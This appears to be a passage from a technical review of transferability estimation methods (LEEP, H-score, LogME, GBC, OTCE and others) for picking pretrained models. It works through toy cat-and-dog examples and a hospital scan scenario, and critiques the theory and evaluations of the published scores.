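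That baseline depends on the target. It is -4.61 for 100 equally common classes, and -0.45 for two classes when one is five times as common as the other. This doesn't matter when the hospital compares models on the same scans, but it distorts comparisons between targets. *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021) therefore divides LEEP by the entropy of the target labels and adds 1, so that an uninformative model scores 0. The example then scores 0.51. The paper tested the correction on targets with 2 to 100 classes, measuring accuracy relative to random guessing. For one network, the correlation between the score and this relative accuracy improved from -0.95 to 0.66, but for another it only rose from -0.95 to -0.73.

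The same effect probably raised the correlations in the original LEEP paper, because adding classes lowers both LEEP and accuracy regardless of what the model has learned. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues found Pearson correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between LEEP and accuracy on 200 targets with 2 to 100 classes, but only 0.34 to 0.86 on small targets with a fixed number of classes.

LEEP can also overestimate how well a model will transfer when there are few examples, because it builds and tests its simple classifier on the same labels. Suppose a model with 1,000 source classes puts each of the hospital's 500 scans in a different class with certainty. Each scan's class then predicts its label perfectly, so LEEP is 0 even if the labels are random. *PACTran* (2022) notes that LEEP behaves more like training error than like error on new data.

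Finally, LEEP needs a source classifier whose probabilities add up to one, which models trained without labels don't have. Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) left LEEP out of their comparison in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* because their chest X-ray network gives a separate probability for each disease. Pándy and colleagues point out that even where LEEP applies, it gives different scores to two models with the same feature extractor but different heads, although fine-tuning replaces the head.

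### H-score: variance between classes

Frozen features are available for any network, however it was trained. The H-score asks how much of their variance lies between the target classes. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, a paper they first presented in 2019, define it for features $f$ with mean zero as

$$H(f) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\mathrm{cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(\mathbb{E}[f|Y])\right)$$

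The second covariance is computed after replacing each image's features with the average for its class. Multiplying by the inverse of the total covariance avoids counting the same information twice when two features carry it.

Consider two models that each produce a single feature. Model A gives the two cats the values 3 and 1 and the two dogs -1 and -3. Model B gives the cats 3 and -1 and the dogs 1 and -3. The total variance is 5 for both. The class averages are 2 and -2 for model A, so the variance between classes is 4 and the H-score is 4/5, or 0.8. For model B the averages are 1 and -1, and the H-score is 0.2.

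Bao and colleagues derive the score from the log-loss, which is cross-entropy with natural logarithms. If inputs carry only weak information about the labels, the lowest log-loss a linear head can reach is about the entropy of the labels minus half the H-score. For model B, this approximation gives 0.593, and the true minimum is 0.587. For model A, it gives 0.293, but a head can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero because a threshold at zero separates the classes perfectly. The approximation is therefore poor for the good models that a hospital most wants to tell apart.

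If a linear model predicts the class labels in a suitable numerical code, the H-score equals the number of classes minus one, minus the smallest squared error the model can achieve. Similarly, *H-ensemble* (2023) states that maximising the H-score is equivalent to minimising the loss in maximal correlation regression, which matches features with numerical codes for the labels.

The H-score cannot rank models that have at least as many features as there are images. A linear model can then generally fit any labels on the sample, so the smallest squared error is zero and every such model has an H-score equal to the number of classes minus one. ResNet-18 has 512 features and the hospital has 500 scans, so with two classes the score would be 1 whether or not the features were useful.

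This explains an odd pattern in the results of Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues. In all 11 of their tests of ResNet-18 on small targets, which had at most 360 images, the correlation between the H-score and transfer performance was close to zero. For ResNet-20, a smaller network with 64 features, the correlation on small targets was between 0.74 and 0.90.

### The shrinkage correction

Ibrahim and colleagues trace the H-score's poor results to the estimate of the total covariance. They pull this estimate towards a simpler one, in which every feature has the same variance and no two features are correlated. If $\Sigma_f$ is the total covariance of $d$ features and $\Sigma_z$ the covariance between classes, the corrected score is

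$$H_\alpha(f) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\left[(1-\alpha)\Sigma_f + \alpha\sigma I\right]^{-1}(1-\alpha)\Sigma_z\right), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_f)/d$$

A formula sets $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the data, with more shrinkage when the covariance estimate is noisier. The total covariance is the sum of the within-class and between-class covariances, so the same shrinkage must apply to both, which is why $\Sigma_z$ is multiplied by $1-\alpha$.

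Suppose a task has three classes and a model has two uncorrelated features, one with variance 1.9 and one with variance 0.1. Differences between classes account for 80% of the first feature's variance and, perhaps by chance, all of the second's. The features therefore contribute 0.8 and 1 to the plain H-score. Shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.2$ changes these contributions to 0.71 and 0.29. Shrinkage mostly reduces the influence of features that hardly vary, which are the ones most likely to separate the classes by chance.

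On small tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, the correction raised the score's correlation with accuracy for one network from -0.14 to 0.81. The correction alone was not enough for choosing among networks with different numbers of features. In a test with nine networks and 50 images per class, the corrected score correlated at only 0.02 with accuracy after retraining the head. The correlation rose to 0.86 when Ibrahim and colleagues first reduced each network's output to 128 random combinations of its features.

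The slowest step in computing the plain H-score is the covariance matrix, which takes time proportional to the number of images times the square of the number of features. For small samples, Ibrahim and colleagues rearranged the calculation to avoid inverting a large matrix. With 500 images, 1,000 features and 50 classes, their version took 36 milliseconds, compared with 376 for the plain H-score and 185 for LogME. They report that it is three to ten times as fast as LogME, but with 5,000 features the two took about the same time.

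### LogME: the evidence for a linear model

Another way to avoid rewarding an overfitted head is to average over many possible heads. You and colleagues do this in LogME, the logarithm of the maximum evidence. They assume that a label $y$ is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, and that the weights $w$ of this function also come from a Gaussian distribution. The evidence is the probability density of all the labels, averaged over the weights:

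$$p(y|F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w|\alpha)\,p(y|F,w,\beta)\,dw$$

Here $F$ is the table of features, with one row for each of the $n$ images and one column for each of the $D$ features. A large $\alpha$ means that the weights are probably small, and a large $\beta$ means that there is little noise. A model with many features can fit the labels well with a few special settings of its weights, but those settings contribute little to the average. The integral has an exact solution:

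$$\log p = \frac{n}{2}\log\frac{\beta}{2\pi} + \frac{D}{2}\log\alpha - \frac{\beta}{2}\|Fm-y\|^2 - \frac{\alpha}{2}\|m\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|A|$$

with $A = \alpha I + \beta F^\top F$ and average weights $m = \beta A^{-1}F^\top y$.

The algorithm looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the evidence as large as possible. It starts with both at 1 and repeats two updates:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{\|m\|^2}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{n-\gamma}{\|Fm-y\|^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\beta\sigma_i}{\alpha+\beta\sigma_i}$$

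The $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$, and $\gamma$ is roughly the number of weights that the data determine. You et al. found that three rounds were usually enough. LogME is the resulting log evidence divided by $n$.

Suppose the cats are labelled 1 and the dogs -1. Model A's evidence is highest at $\alpha = 6.8$ and $\beta = 3.75$, which gives a LogME of -1.07. For model B, an ordinary least-squares fit would use a weight of 0.2 and reduce the mean squared error from 1 to 0.8. But the evidence is highest when the weight is zero, because four images are too few to support a relationship this weak. Its LogME is -1.42, the same as for a model whose feature is pure noise.

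For more than two classes, You and colleagues run a separate regression for each class, with label 1 for images in the class and 0 for the rest, and average the results. Using regression makes the calculation exact but does not suit class labels well. If the linear function returns 1.5 for an image that belongs to the class, LogME counts the extra 0.5 as an error, although the output would be correct and confident as a classification.

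A direct implementation of LogME would be too slow, taking about $10^{13}$ operations for 1,000 features, 10,000 images and 1,000 classes. Kaichao You and colleagues decompose $F^\top F$ once and reuse the result for all classes, which cuts this to about $2 \times 10^{10}$. For ResNet-50 on a dataset of aircraft photographs, LogME took 50 seconds, including 37 to extract the features. Fine-tuning took 161,000 seconds, more than 3,000 times as long, but that includes a search for good training settings. If the search covered the 49 combinations described for the paper's main experiment, a single fine-tuning run took about 55 minutes, or 66 times as long as LogME.

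### GBC: overlap between classes

The H-score and LogME both describe how well a linear function of the features fits the labels. Pándy and colleagues instead measure how much the classes overlap. They represent each class $c$ by a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$. The Bhattacharyya distance between two classes is

$$D_B(i,j) = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}}$$

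where $\Sigma$ is the average of the two covariances. The overlap is $e^{-D_B}$, which is 1 for identical clouds and close to 0 for clouds that lie far apart. GBC, the Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient, is the negative sum of the overlaps:

$$\mathrm{GBC} = -\sum_{i \ne j} e^{-D_B(i,j)}$$

For model A, the class means are 4 apart and each class has a variance of 2, so the distance is 1 and the overlap is 0.37. The sum counts each pair of classes twice, so the score is -0.74. For model B, the means are 2 apart and each variance is 8, so the overlap is 0.94 and the score is -1.88.

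Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class is rarely possible because classes usually have too few images. One dataset in the paper, of bird photographs, has about 30 per class. Pándy and colleagues therefore reduce the features to their 64 main directions of variation and assume that each class's features vary equally in every direction. This worked best of the settings they compared on CIFAR-10, and using 64 dimensions for every network makes the networks' scores comparable.

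These simplifications can make GBC overestimate the overlap between classes. Two long, thin clouds lying side by side may be easy to separate, but GBC models them as round and computes a large overlap. A class can also consist of several groups. If healthy scans from two machines form separate clusters with the tumour scans between them, the mean of the healthy class falls among the tumour scans. GBC then computes almost complete overlap, even though a nonlinear classifier could separate the classes.

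In its original test, with nine networks and eight target datasets, GBC did better than the older scores. Its average weighted tau was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for LEEP, 0.22 for the H-score and 0.15 for LogME. In an earlier test by You and colleagues, LogME had reached values of about 0.5 or more on each of nine datasets. That test used other versions of the networks and searched for good training settings for each network and dataset, while Pándy and colleagues fine-tuned every network with the same settings. Wang and colleagues found little agreement in their survey on which score is most reliable, since even small changes in the set-up can change which one does best.

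### Scores that change one part

*Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks* (2019) introduced negative conditional entropy (NCE), a score that predates LEEP. NCE measures how well source labels predict target labels for the same images. If the images have no source labels, one can use the source class the model predicts as most likely for each image, but this ignores how confident the model is.

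Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues state that LEEP is never lower than NCE plus the average log-probability of the most likely source classes. The cats and dogs show that this is not true in general. The most likely source class predicts each label perfectly, so NCE is 0, and the average log-probability is -0.20, but LEEP is -0.34. The proof in *LEEP* (2020) goes wrong by using LEEP's own estimates of $\hat P(y|z)$ where NCE uses counts of the most likely classes. (OTCE, which needs the source data as well, combines NCE with a distance between the domains.)

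NLEEP fits a mixture of Gaussians to the target features and uses the resulting clusters in place of LEEP's source classes, so it also works for models without a source classifier. *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces TransRate, which estimates how many fewer bits it takes to encode the features once the labels are known. TransRate can compare the layers of a network as well as whole networks, which helps in deciding how many layers to keep.

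PACTran replaces LEEP's fit to the sample with a PAC-Bayes bound on the risk after fine-tuning, so a good fit to few examples counts for less. According to Hossain and colleagues, SFDA first transforms the features to separate the classes better, then makes the easy examples harder to classify. ETran, an energy-based score, also measures whether the target inputs resemble the model's pre-training data.

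### Predicting a number

A hospital might want to use a scan to predict a patient's age instead of a diagnosis. LEEP, the H-score and GBC need class labels. TransRate can be used if the ages are divided into bins and each bin is treated as a class, but this discards the order of the bins. LogME applies directly because it is a regression method.

Nguyen and colleagues, in their work on regression, propose something simpler. Their Linear MSE score is the negative squared error of a linear model on the frozen features, with a penalty on large weights:

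$$-\min_{A,b}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|y_i - Aw^*(x_i) - b\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_F^2\right]$$

Here $w^*(x_i)$ are the features of scan $i$, $A$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the linear model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A second score, Label MSE, uses the old model's predictions in place of its features. For example, if a model predicts bone age from X-rays of the hand and the hospital wants to predict height, the score measures how well a linear function of the predicted bone age fits the patients' heights. This takes less time because a model usually has far fewer outputs than features. If the X-rays already have measured bone ages, one can use those instead, without a model.

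The penalty keeps Linear MSE from giving a perfect score to every model with more features than scans, but it also makes the score depend on the scale of the features. With the labels 1 and -1 and $\lambda = 1$, model A scores -0.33. If all its features were half as large, it would score -0.56, although a head with doubled weights would make the same predictions. One should therefore bring the features of different networks to a common scale before comparing their scores. LogME avoids this problem by choosing $\alpha$ separately for each model.

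Nguyen and colleagues tested their scores on predicting the positions of body parts in photographs of birds and monkeys. They report correlations 12% to 36% better on average than those of earlier regression scores, and at least 27% less computing time.

### Segmentation and the shape of boundaries

Outlining a tumour means giving a label to every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. Suppose a scan has a million voxels and the tumour takes up 5,000. A model that labels everything as background is right for 99.5% of the voxels but finds none of the tumour. Researchers therefore usually measure segmentation by the Dice score, which is zero for this model. The score is twice the number of voxels shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of the sizes of the two outlines.

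A score that pools all voxels has the same weakness, because most voxels are background far from any tumour. Bao and colleagues computed a separate H-score for each pixel position and averaged them, which ignores how neighbouring pixels relate. Segmentation errors tend to occur at the edge of an organ or tumour, so a useful score has to measure whether the features change there.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation of Medical Foundation Models for Segmentation*, look at small patches along the true boundaries. In each patch they link the voxels by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all points with the smallest total length, where length is the distance between features. The leakage rate is the share of links that join voxels of different classes:

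$$\rho = \frac{\text{links between different classes}}{\text{voxels in the patch} - 1}$$

The boundary score is 1 minus the average leakage rate. If the cats and dogs were four voxels of two tissues, model A's tree would link 3 to 1, 1 to -1, and -1 to -3. Only the middle link joins different classes, so its leakage rate is 1/3. Model B's tree has the same links, but all three join different classes, so its leakage rate is 1.

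They add a global score for the layout of whole organs. It is the total length of an ideal tree minus that of the feature tree. In the ideal tree, links within a class have zero length and links between classes have their usual length up to a limit. The global score is highest when each class forms a tight cluster, and it is less sensitive to mixing. Models A and B both have a feature tree of length 6 and an ideal tree of length 2, so both score -4.

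A related paper, *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026), divides the difference by the length of the feature tree, class by class, so that the scale of the features no longer matters. As printed, the new formula can favour the wrong model. It gives model A -0.5 and model B 0, the highest possible score, because links between different classes have the same length in both terms and cancel out.

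The final score is a weighted average of the global and boundary scores, with more weight on the global score when the task has more classes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven models and six segmentation tasks, where its weighted tau averaged 0.72. CCFV, an earlier score for medical segmentation, averaged 0.55, while LogME, LEEP and GBC averaged -0.28, -0.26 and -0.51. The models were trained without labels and have no source classifier, so the LEEP result must depend on some substitute for one. Pándy and colleagues had found that GBC did better than other scores on most measures for segmenting ordinary photographs.

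On four of the tasks, the global score alone averaged 0.44 and the boundary score alone 0.48, but together they reached 0.71. The boundary score was better for strokes and multiple sclerosis lesions, and the global score was better for heart structures and brain vessels. Scoring all seven models took an average of seven minutes in three timed tasks, compared with 610 minutes for CCFV and more than 3,000 for fine-tuning.

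### What the proofs cover

All the proofs below concern frozen features. Most are about the sample or an idealised distribution, and only one bounds the expected loss on new data.

| Score | Head that fits the theory | Proved link to performance |
|---|---|---|
| LEEP | Any set of heads that includes LEEP's simple classifier | The best head's average log-likelihood on the sample is at least LEEP |
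| H-score | Linear | Exact for squared error; approximate for log-loss when the inputs say little about the labels |
| LogME | Linear, with Gaussian noise | None |
| GBC | Best possible | Bounds the lowest possible error rate from above if the classes are Gaussian |
| TransRate | Best possible | Bounds the log-likelihood from both sides if all classes are equally common |
| Label MSE | Network that can represent any linear function | Bounds the expected squared error on new data from above |
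| Leakage rate | Best possible | At least half the lowest possible error rate, given enough independent examples |

The result for LEEP follows from its definition as the log-likelihood of one particular classifier. The best head in a set that contains this classifier can't do worse. In the example, the best head has an average log-loss of at most 0.34, or 0.49 in base 2. Since cross-entropy in base 2 is never lower than the error rate, the best head is wrong on at most 49% of the four images. A low LEEP doesn't show that the best head is poor, because a head much better than the LEEP classifier may exist. For example, two models with LEEP scores of -0.34 and -0.50 could have best heads with log-likelihoods of -0.30 and -0.10, respectively, and LEEP would then rank the models in the wrong order.

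GBC gives a bound in the other direction. For Gaussian classes, the lowest possible error rate is at most a quarter of the score's absolute value. The bound is 18% for model A, while two Gaussian classes with its means and variances could be separated with an error of 8%. The bound requires the true means and covariances, and it fails if the spherical Gaussians that Pándy and colleagues fit do not match the classes.

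The bound on the leakage rate has a short proof. Each point's nearest neighbour is also its neighbour in the minimum spanning tree. If the two belong to different classes, the tree contains a link between classes, and each such link accounts for at most two points. The number of links between classes is therefore at least half the number of points whose nearest neighbour has a different label. With enough examples, a classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier, so the number of links is also at least half the best classifier's number of errors. The abstract states the bound the other way round, with leakage as a lower bound on the error. The large-sample step assumes independent examples, but neighbouring voxels in a patch are far from independent.

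For regression, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the new model is at most the error measured by the Label MSE score plus a term that depends on the size of the target dataset and the complexity of the network. This is the only result in the table about error on new data. It holds when the feature extractor stays frozen and only the head is retrained. Like LEEP's bound, it limits only how poorly the model can perform, so a poor Label MSE does not rule out a good model.

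Fine-tuning also changes the features, and no proof in the table shows that the models keep their ranking when this happens. Bao and colleagues say that their theory holds exactly only if the layers added for the new task are linear, and You and colleagues leave the effect of changing features to future work. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues transferred nine networks trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-100. LEEP predicted accuracy well when they retrained only the head, but none of LEEP, NCE, the H-score and ImageNet accuracy predicted it well when they fine-tuned the whole network. They suggest that performance after fine-tuning also depends on the network's size and design, which none of these scores takes into account.

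## Scores that compare source data with target data

Scores such as LEEP and LogME need only a model and labelled target data. If the hospital can also get the model's original training data, it can check how closely those scans resemble its own, and whether scans that look alike have matching labels. It can also compare datasets before anyone trains a model on them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

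### Matching scans by optimal transport

OTCE, short for optimal transport based conditional entropy, combines both checks in one score. In *OTCE*, Tan, Li and Huang first pass the source and target images through the source model's frozen feature extractor. They then match the two sets of features by optimal transport, which turns one collection of points into another with the least total movement.

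Suppose the extractor produces a single feature, with values 0 and 4 for two source scans and 1 and 6 for two target scans. The cost of matching two scans is the squared distance between their features:

| | Target scan at 1 | Target scan at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Source scan at 0 | 1 | 36 |
| Source scan at 4 | 9 | 4 |

Each source scan has half of the total weight to give away, and each target scan must receive half. Matching 0 with 1 and 4 with 6 costs (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5. The opposite matching costs (36 + 9)/2, or 22.5, and any mixture of the two costs something in between. The best plan is therefore the first one, and the domain difference is 2.5. For larger datasets, the plan is a table of weights $\pi^*_{ij}$, and the domain difference is

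$$W_D = \sum_{i,j}\|\theta(x_s^i)-\theta(x_t^j)\|^2\,\pi^*_{ij}$$

where $\theta$ is the feature extractor. Tan and colleagues also reward plans that spread each scan's weight over several partners, which makes the problem much faster to solve. (The paper prints this term with the wrong sign, so that it would penalise spreading.)

The plan also links the labels. Adding up the weights of all matched pairs with source label $y_s$ and target label $y_t$ gives a joint probability $\hat P(y_s,y_t)$. The task difference is the conditional entropy of the target labels:

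$$W_T = -\sum_{y_s,y_t}\hat P(y_s,y_t)\log\frac{\hat P(y_s,y_t)}{\hat P(y_s)}$$

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain a target label remains once we know the label of the matching source scan. Suppose the source labels are "nodule" and "clear", equally common, and the target labels are "tumour" and "healthy". If nodule scans match tumour scans 80% of the time and clear scans match healthy ones 80% of the time, the conditional entropy is 0.50 nats. It would be zero if each source label always went with the same target label, and 0.69 if the source labels carried no information about the target labels.

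The entropy is also zero if nodules always match healthy scans. This suits Tan and colleagues' definition of transfer, in which a new head learns the target labels and can reverse the source labels. But it makes OTCE unsuitable for judging a detector that the hospital wants to use unchanged. Like LEEP, OTCE can overrate a source with many classes when there are few target scans.

The theory behind the conditional entropy covers only tasks with the same images but different labels. For these tasks, the retrained model's log-likelihood on its training data is at least the source model's log-likelihood minus the conditional entropy. Tan and colleagues extended the idea to different images but did not prove that the bound still holds. They found that the entropy alone was not enough, perhaps because matches between distant features are unreliable, so they added the domain difference.

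### The cost of fitting the weights

The final score is a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{OTCE} = \lambda_1\hat W_D + \lambda_2\hat W_T + b$$

where the hats mark values that Tan and colleagues have standardised. The weights can decide which source wins. Suppose the fitted formula is $0.80 - 0.03\hat W_D - 0.08\hat W_T$. A source with similar images but poorly matching labels, with $\hat W_D=-1$ and $\hat W_T=1$, gets a predicted accuracy of 0.75. A source with the opposite values gets 0.85. With equal weights, the two would tie.

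Finding the weights requires running some real transfers, measuring their accuracy and fitting the formula by least squares. Tan and colleagues did this with 10% of their target tasks. On DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles such as paintings and sketches, they used 40 auxiliary tasks for each source model and trained for 100 epochs on each task. A few tasks were enough for a high correlation, but *Practical Transferability Estimation for Image Classification Tasks* (2021) puts the minimum at three and describes the process as computationally demanding.

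If each of the hospital's 20 candidates came from a different source domain and needed its own weights, three auxiliary transfers per candidate would take 60 training runs. Retraining a head for every candidate on the hospital's own scans would take only 20. Fitting the weights is therefore worthwhile only if the hospital can reuse them for many tasks in the same domains.

Later versions do not need auxiliary tasks. *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task* (2021) keeps only the conditional entropy, which is more convenient but somewhat less accurate. According to *Which Model to Transfer? A Survey on Transferability Estimation* (2024), two faster variants called F-OTCE and JC-OTCE also need no auxiliary tasks.

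### How well OTCE predicted transfer

Tan and colleagues tested OTCE on 2,000 transfers between DomainNet styles. Its Pearson correlation with accuracy after retraining the head averaged 0.97, compared with 0.92 for LEEP. Much of this correlation arose because the number of target classes varied from 10 to 100. When every target had 50 classes, the averages fell to 0.58 for OTCE and 0.43 for LEEP. When the team fine-tuned whole networks on ten images per class, the averages were 0.73 for OTCE and 0.43 for LEEP.

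They also used the scores to choose the best of four source models. OTCE chose correctly 86% of the time. NCE, which uses the source model's predictions instead of a matching, chose correctly 68% of the time. The whole difference came from one target style, quick drawings, where OTCE was right 98% of the time and NCE 2%. On clip art, both were right only 41% of the time.

In a larger comparison, *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) measured final accuracy and the gain over starting from random weights. When both the images and the task changed, OTCE's weighted tau was 0.58 for accuracy and 0.70 for the gain. When only the style of the images changed, it was 0.27 for accuracy and -0.46 for the gain, so OTCE tended to give lower scores to targets that gained more from pre-training. In the same test, three simple distances between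 source and target image features reached 0.52 to 0.54 for the gain.

### A bound from a reference task

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, prove a bound for the case where both images and labels differ. They do not need the model's original training data, which outsiders often cannot get for large models such as CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Instead, they compare the target with a reference task, a labelled dataset on which they train a head for the same frozen features. They then transform the reference task to resemble the target:

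1. Change how common the reference classes are, so that irrelevant ones count less.
2. Replace each reference label with a target label, either always the same one or at random with fixed probabilities.
3. Apply an invertible linear map to the features to bring them closer to the target's.

In the illustration, the reference classes are lion, wolf and bee, and the target classes are cat and dog. The method gives the bee class less weight, relabels lions as cats and wolves as dogs, and uses a linear map to move the wild animals' features towards those of the pets.

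If $h_T$ is the head trained on the target and $h_R$ the head trained on the reference task, the bound on the target's cross-entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell(h_T(z),y)] \le \mathbb{E}_R[C(y)\,\ell(h_R(z),y)] + H(Y''|Y') + \tau\,W$$

The first term is the reference loss after the change in class frequencies described by $C(y)$. The second is the conditional entropy of the new labels given the old ones. If lions and wolves are equally common, and wolves always become dogs but lions become cats 90% of the time, this term is 0.16. In the last term, $W$ is the remaining transport cost between transformed reference features and target features with the same label, and $\tau$ limits how fast the loss can change as the features move. Mehra and colleagues call the sum task-relatedness, although a lower value means the tasks are more closely related.

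The algorithm adjusts the transformations to make the sum as small as possible. For ResNet-18, with ImageNet as the reference and pet photographs as the target, this took 2,000 rounds of 0.17 seconds each, or just under six minutes. The experiments used as many reference classes as target classes and paired them at random. This makes the label term zero, so the algorithm can reduce the sum only by adjusting the linear map.

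The bound can be worse than a trivial one, although Mehra and colleagues describe it as tight. For a network trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on another, the loss was 1.23 and the bound was 2.80, while a head that gives all ten digits the same probability has a loss of 2.30 on any data. With CLIP's features, the loss on the same target was 2.02 and the bound was 2.46. This gap is smaller, but the loss is close to that of guessing, probably because the penalty that enforces $\tau$ prevents confident predictions.

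The sum may rank models well even when it guarantees little. Mehra and colleagues ranked five models on each of three datasets, using a faster version that compares only means and covariances. Its correlation with accuracy after full fine-tuning averaged -0.82. The ideal is -1, because a lower sum should mean higher accuracy. In the same test, LEEP averaged 0.90, and OTCE averaged 0.76 with or without its domain difference. When guessed labels replaced the true target labels, the correlation for task-relatedness was -0.76 on pets and -0.91 on textures but only -0.16 on aircraft. All these figures are uncertain because each dataset had only five models.

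### Deciding whether to transfer at all

Neither score shows whether the hospital would do better by training on its own scans alone. The rule of Zhan and Zeng, called WDJE (Wasserstein distance based joint estimation), does so by comparing a bound on the risk with transfer to the risk without it. The basic bound is

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + k\lambda\,W(p_S(x),p_T(x)) + W(p_S(y),p_T(y)) + kM\phi(\lambda)$$

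The first three terms are the source risk, the transport distance between the inputs, and the transport distance between the label distributions. In the last term, $\phi(\lambda)$ bounds how often the classifier's output changes sharply between matched inputs, and $k$ and $M$ are constants. When there are few target labels, Zhan and Zeng compare them with an equal number of source labels and add a term for the average size of the other source labels.

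Even with target labels, the bound is not valid in general, because the label term depends only on how common each label is. If two hospitals give identical scans opposite labels, and each labels half of them as tumours, a detector that is perfect at one has 100% error at the other. The bound puts this error at no more than 50%, even with the extra term for few labels. Zhan and Zeng also set the weight $k\lambda$ of the input distance to 0.001 instead of estimating it. It is therefore better to judge WDJE by how good its recommendations are than by its theory.

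They tested this advice on many versions of each transfer, with different amounts of target data. In the image tests, they transferred models to parts of CIFAR-100 from either ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the other tests, the models predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines.

| | Image classification | Aircraft engines |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 294 | 294 |
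| Cases where WDJE gave the right advice | 268 | 267 |
| Cases where always transferring was right | 268 | 175 |

On the images, WDJE did no better than always transferring. It correctly rejected 22 harmful transfers but also rejected 22 useful ones. In another set of image tests, with different numbers of classes, it recommended transfer every time.

WDJE was much more useful for the engines. All its rejections came from two of the six pairs of engine datasets, and transfer almost never helped in those two. However, its recommendation was almost the same for all 49 versions of each pair, so the result rests on six pairs rather than 294 independent decisions.

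### Transfer in two directions

Transfer from A to B can work much better than transfer from B to A. Pándy and colleagues note that ImageNet is probably a very good source for CIFAR-10, while the reverse is probably not true. The one-sided transfer measure can reflect this, but an ordinary distance cannot, because it is the same in both directions. This is true even of the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which includes the difference between two examples' classes in the cost of matching them. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes two transfers where the easier one has the larger Wasserstein distance (the cost of an optimal transport plan).

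OTCE's conditional entropy depends on direction. Suppose the source labels are the ten digits, the target labels are "odd" and "even", and the transport plan matches each digit with itself. The digit determines whether the number is odd, so the entropy is zero. In the other direction, each target label leaves five equally likely digits, so the entropy is 1.61 nats.

In a study of pneumonia in chest X-rays, Hossain and colleagues looked for a simpler way to tell which direction of transfer works better. Their five datasets gave 20 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, they used DANN to train a network on labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They also tested models trained on the source alone. The mean AUROC was 0.866 with adaptation and 0.830 without.

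Before training, they measured how well a frozen network's features separated healthy images from pneumonia. For each image, let $a$ be the average distance to other images of its class and $b$ the average distance to images of the other class. The silhouette score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over all images. For the earlier cats and dogs, it is 0.47 for model A, which separates the classes, and -0.25 for model B, which mixes them.

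| Dataset | Patients | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Kermany | Children | 0.154 |
| NIH-RSNA | Adults | 0.127 |
| PadChest | Adults | 0.067 |
| CheXpert | Adults | 0.033 |
| PRF | Children in rural Bangladesh | 0.009 |

Models transferred better to more separable targets. A dataset's silhouette score had a correlation of 0.934 with its average AUC as a target, which ranged from 0.762 for PRF to 0.968 for NIH-RSNA. Models transferred worse from more separable sources. The silhouette score had a correlation of -0.922 with average AUC as a source, which ranged from 0.816 for Kermany to 0.893 for CheXpert. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an easy source from a few features peculiar to that dataset, but has to learn more widely useful features from a harder one.

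The correlation of -0.922 between a source's separability and its average AUC is not evidence that overlapping classes make a better source, because each source's average excludes its own dataset as a target. PRF's average leaves out the hardest target, PRF itself, and NIH-RSNA's average leaves out the easiest, NIH-RSNA itself. Even if the source made no difference, so that every transfer to a given target had the same AUC, the source averages would be perfectly negatively correlated with the target averages, and their correlation with separability would be -0.934.

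If the source made no difference, PRF would average 0.892 as a source and Kermany at least 0.84. Kermany actually averaged 0.816, so it does seem to be a poor source. Nothing suggests that PRF is an unusually good one, since no dataset averaged more than 0.893.

Transfer towards the more separable dataset worked better than transfer in the reverse direction in all 10 pairs with adaptation and in 8 of 10 without. The size of the difference in separability was not significantly correlated with a pair's average performance (r = -0.30, p = 0.31).

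A target-only score can be used to choose the direction of transfer by comparing its values on the two datasets, although Hossain and colleagues argue that such a score can't predict direction. Six of the seven published scores in their table rank the datasets in the same order as the silhouette score, so using any of these six would lead to the same choice of direction for every pair. A hospital rarely has this choice, since its own scans are always the target.

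Five datasets allow only 120 ways of reassigning the silhouette scores, so no p-value for these correlations can be lower than about 0.008. Hossain and colleagues did not correct for testing many relationships and call the results exploratory. The AUC for each adapted pair is the highest that the network reached during training, as measured with target labels, so a hospital without those labels could get a lower AUC. The study used only one adaptation method and one disease.

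### When the source data is too large or secret

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images. Matching them with the hospital's 500 scans would take a table with 600 million entries, one for each pair of images, and matching them with 50,000 target images would take 60 billion. Zhan and Zeng used a sample of about 30 ImageNet images per class, or 30,000 in all.

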